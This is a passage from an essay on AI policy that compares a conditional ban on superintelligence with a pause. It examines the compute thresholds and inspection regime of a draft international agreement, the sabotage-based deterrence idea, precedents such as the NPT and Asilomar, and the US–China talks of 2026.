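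Counting future generations changes the answer even more. Suppose people care only about whether humanity survives to have a long future, and dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. By the same reasoning, they should wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%. McAleese (2022) explains in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that the result depends on how the danger from AI compares with other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that a good superintelligence might reduce. At the present rate of deaths, well over a billion people would also die during those 29 years.

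Bostrom leaves the question of future generations for later work. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told a critic he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct view, just that it may be part of a better one.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this inadequate because policymakers may take the numbers literally. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a thousand years of life, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient chooses to have surgery, but nobody has asked most of the world whether it wants to take this risk. Haggstrom would require the consent of a solid majority. Consent would not reduce the risk, but requiring it is a good answer to anyone who infers from an average that a company may take the risk for everyone.

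### Where a pause and a ban meet

Bostrom is open to some pauses, but he lists many ways one could go wrong. If a pause came too early, people might refuse another when they needed it. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, AI might leap ahead when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up, but he admits that such leads last only a few months. For a close race between the United States and China, he suggests that both suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

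That is close to what some supporters of prevention want. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe, while people keep using today's safe applications. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, like Yudkowsky and Soares. The pause that Anthropic described in June would require the same companies to do many of the same things.

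| | Conditional ban | Pause with strict conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Development has stopped | Development continues |
| What would change it | Evidence of safety, and in some versions public support | Evidence of danger, such as a model crossing a threshold |
| If experts disagree | Development stays stopped | Development continues |
| What companies do during a halt | Stop building more capable models and let others check | The same |

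The third row matters most because experts will probably disagree. Under a conditional ban, a company that wants to continue has to persuade the doubters, whereas under a pause with a trigger, the doubters have to persuade the company or its government, and only the company may have the evidence they need. Governments could reduce this difference by requiring companies to publish the evidence and automatically halting development at any company that doesn't.

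The choice of trigger could remove most of the remaining disagreement between supporters of a strict pause and supporters of a conditional ban. If governments set the trigger at AI leading a quarter of a company's research, a level Anthropic had already passed by September, a strict pause would begin at once and both groups could sign the same agreement. They would still disagree about when to end the pause.

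## Could a ban be enforced?

A strict pause and a conditional ban would both need a way to check that everyone had stopped. The most detailed proposal is Scher and colleagues' draft international agreement, which has fifteen articles and borrows heavily from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. They present its numbers as best guesses that need further study and accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

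### The draft agreement

The draft forbids superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it exists, so the draft limits how many arithmetic operations developers may use to train it.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Developers submit their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
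| More than 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 on a model that already exists | Forbidden |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The ceiling would therefore rule out new models as large as those companies were already training when the drafters chose it, though people could keep using existing models.

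Inspectors can only enforce a limit on operations if they know where the chips are. The draft would give each country 120 days to find every connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips designed for AI), list it and put it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A group that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

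Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Inside the data centres, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Cameras, power readings and slow cables would help. Slow cables would hinder training because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only run one.

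Counting chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with fewer operations. The draft therefore restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI, cheaper training, training on scattered computers, and better AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited parts, but work on applications such as drug discovery could continue. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading companies have only about 5,000 researchers. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad.

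If one country suspected another of cheating, the other would have five days to explain itself. Members could respond with sanctions, cyber sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres, including those in countries that had never signed. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse, and a single cautious project under international monitoring.

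### Thresholds that have to keep falling

The draft is most vulnerable to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take

10^26 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 5 × 10^23

in three years, which is below the draft's ceiling. Scher and colleagues assumed a threefold improvement each year, based on an earlier estimate. In that case the same result would still take about 4 × 10^24.

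The table shows how long a hidden group of H100s would need to reproduce a result that takes 10^26 operations today. It uses the drafters' assumptions about how fast the chips work in practice and how hard they would be to find.

| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding them | Today | In 3 years, at threefold a year | In 3 years, at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably good | 4 months | 4 days | 13 hours |
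| 1,000 | Unclear | 3 years | 6 weeks | 5 days |
| 100 | Poor | 32 years | 14 months | 8 weeks |
| 16 | Owners need not declare them | 200 years | 7 years | 11 months |

At the faster rate, someone could finish the training in under a year on chips that the draft allows people to own without reporting them. The training would be illegal, but inspectors would have no particular reason to visit. These figures somewhat overstate what a small group could do, since 16 chips may not have enough memory and a real project also needs chips for experiments. Some inventions help only in very large training runs, so hidden projects might also benefit less than average.

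Information from Anthropic in December made the problem look more urgent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He said outside estimates had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, though he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

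In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another commenter replied that Anthropic had said "most", so its largest models may have used more. The news is worst for rules with high thresholds. For example, California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations, so it would miss most of that year's Claude models. The draft's ceiling is a hundred times lower, but algorithms improving sixfold each year would make up that difference in about two and a half years, and sooner for a model that started well below 10^26.

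Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested limits based on pretraining loss as an alternative. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss falls when algorithms improve as well as when companies use more chips, so unlike a compute threshold, the limit would not need to keep changing.

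However, pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it has drawbacks that a complete system would have to make up for. Companies might also reach the limit sooner than they expected. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss in OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. At the new rate, a margin that would once have lasted a year lasts less than two months.

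A different approach is to limit what companies use their chips for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log its work and publish the share of compute that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20%. They accept that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. The limit would slow the search for better algorithms, because experiments need chips. It would not cover undeclared chips, and someone would have to decide which research counts as making AI more capable.

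Scher and colleagues expected thresholds to erode and included several ways to respond. The agreement's chief official could lower a threshold at once for thirty days, after which the governments in charge would have to confirm the change. Inspectors would test newly trained models to learn what each amount of compute could achieve, and developers could use only approved techniques in monitored runs. Most importantly, the research ban is meant to slow the improvement itself. If it reduced the rate from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would stay above the ceiling for about eleven years. The agreement therefore depends even more on controlling research than on counting chips, although research is much harder to see. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations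 needed about sevenfold.

Another of the drafters' assumptions has weakened since 2025, when they wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence just by running. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research. If existing models can do forbidden research, inspectors have to check what those models are working on, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. The drafters had warned that such checks would be more invasive and that delay could make them impossible, so their agreement would have been easier to enforce in 2025 than at the end of 2026.

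### Inspecting the United States and China

The draft puts a council in charge, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Both must agree before inspectors can make a surprise visit to a suspected site, so each could veto a visit on its own territory. These visits are modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. Even so, no country has ever requested an inspection of this kind under the convention.

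A veto would look suspicious, and each country could still monitor the other with satellites, spies and inspections of declared sites. But if one found a secret data centre in the other, the council could not rule against the offender without the offender's agreement. Enforcement between the two most important members would therefore depend on the threats each could make against the other.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had already proposed relying on such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks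 on its training runs and, if those failed, with strikes on its data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try, even without a treaty or much trust between rivals.

Enforcing a ban by threat of sabotage requires good information. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody can see, whereas a state that wants to stop a superintelligence has to attack beforehand, based on an estimate of how close its rival is. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that a rival's project will soon give the rival lasting dominance, which the government counts as a loss of 100. Sabotage would stop the project but carries a 30% chance of a war, which the government counts as a loss of 60. The expected loss is then 20 from waiting and 18 from sabotage, so the government attacks, even though there was an 80% chance that the project would not have led to dominance.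 If inspections convinced the government that the chance of dominance was only 5%, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 5 and it would hold back.

Threats are therefore less dangerous when combined with inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that states agree in advance on which actions count as escalation, and that they build data centres far from cities. Under the draft agreement, a member that attacked would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. The other members would promise not to treat a justified, limited attack as aggression, but countries outside the agreement would not have made that promise.

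Iran's nuclear programme is a discouraging example. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, had destroyed many of the country's uranium centrifuges by 2010, but the programme continued. In June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas the United States and China both have them. An AI project may also be harder to set back than a uranium plant, because its staff can keep copies of the weights and code elsewhere.

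### Competition, secret projects and downloaded models

The leading country would give up the most by signing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead, but they think its leaders would accept this once they understood the danger. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join.

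Under the draft, only members could buy AI chips or run large clusters, which gives other countries a strong incentive to sign if they import their chips. The incentive would be weaker for China, which is building its own supply chain, but the agreement can't work without China anyway.

A government might also sign and then cheat. A secret project would need chips, electricity and skilled people, and any of those people might reveal it. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, and today a smaller one would take years to do a training run of 10^26 operations. But their draft allows less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres. Many governments would refuse to sign without this concession, but a government would also be most likely to hide a project at these sites.

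A ban would also have to deal with models that people have already downloaded. The drafters counted between 50 and 100 models above their training ceiling by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones with published weights. They hope to prevent large modifications by capping further training at 10^23 operations. Sixteen H100s could reach that cap in about ten weeks, so anyone willing to break the law could exceed it without a large data centre. People can also get more out of an old model by using better instructions or software tools, which the training limits don't cover. The agreement would therefore leave the best model already in circulation in use, and the longer governments wait, the better that model will be.

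### Surveillance and abuse of power

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been useful or mixed, but one could be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from cheap materials. Governments could then have prevented disaster only by watching almost everyone, and he describes a system in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones. He recognises that a tyrant could misuse such a system but argues that some technologies might leave no safer choice.

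The more people who are able to break a ban, the more surveillance it needs. As long as building a superintelligence takes thousands of specialised chips, the authorities can concentrate on data centres, chip factories and perhaps tens of thousands of researchers. If it could be done on home computers, they would have to watch far more people. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. They argue for restricting research early largely because a fairly narrow intrusion now might prevent a much wider one later. A critic could answer that governments seldom give up such powers, and that interviewing researchers about their work is already a serious restriction on science.

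The enforcers could also abuse their position. The council's two members, the United States and China, could amend the agreement without a vote from other countries, which would have to accept rules that might later change. A country that objected could leave only by giving up most of its AI hardware. The council could admit more members, but it would not have to.

The drafters reply that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, and they think one to ten people might then control it. They also suggest limiting the inspectors' powers, sharing control among countries and making the process more transparent. Their comparison is persuasive for anyone who thinks a company will soon build a superintelligence that it can control, but less so for someone who thinks superintelligence is a long way off, because on that view the agreement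 would create new powers to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

### Earlier attempts to restrict a technology

Supporters of a ban often point to nuclear controls. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that private companies can't enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. It adds that the United States regulates everything from new drugs to hair styling, often too strictly. These examples show that governments can slow a technology. But a ban on superintelligence, unlike most such rules, might fail if a few people broke it.

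The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, has 191 parties, and inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. It probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty has worked partly because making bomb material takes large, specialised plants. It also let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, while the AI agreement would require the leaders in AI to stop too. Advanced chips are about as hard to make in secret as bomb material, but each year AI developers find ways to get the same results with a sixth as much computing power, and bomb designers have made no comparable savings in uranium.

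In 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and scientists generally complied. At a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, they replaced the pause with safety guidelines that still prohibited some especially dangerous experiments. The field was small, public agencies paid for much of the work, and companies had little money at stake. Scientists could also see how the pause would end, because they knew how to test whether a laboratory could contain a microbe. Supporters of a conditional ban on superintelligence don't yet have a comparable test.

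The ban on human germline editing, or changing genes that children will inherit, survived a violation. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, despite wide agreement that nobody should do this yet. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and by 2020 about 75 countries prohibited the practice. One small team with fairly ordinary equipment could break the rule, but the harm was limited to a few children, and the outcry strengthened the ban.

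Mirror life is the closest parallel to superintelligence, because scientists urged prevention before anyone had created it. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such organisms, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create the bacteria without strong evidence that doing so was safe, but that research on harmless mirror molecules continue. They thought creating mirror bacteria would take at least a decade.

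This restraint has required little sacrifice so far, because nobody was close to making mirror bacteria, few people expected to profit from them, and no government feared that a rival would make them first. AI companies, however, already earn money from the models that lead towards superintelligence, and both leading countries see AI as a source of power. The mirror-life example shows that researchers sometimes give up their own project because of a danger nobody has observed, but it doesn't yet show that they would do so if investors and generals were urging them to continue.

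### US–China talks in late 2026

By late 2026, the United States and China, which would have to lead such an agreement, had begun to discuss much smaller steps. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported in September that the two governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Mistrust and accusations of AI theft made progress difficult. A summit in Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

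The two sides did agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks by November. The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but they are further from the drafters' plan than the name suggests. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese statement calls the talks an AI dialogue.

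Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even if both countries kept the promise, it would not limit how they train their models.

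Scher and colleagues' list of immediate steps includes setting up a hotline between the two governments and keeping advanced chips in a small group of countries. These steps can conflict. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips were among the strains on the improved relationship just after the Shenzhen meeting. Such restrictions may make a future ban easier to police, but they also give China another reason to build a chip industry that outsiders can't monitor.
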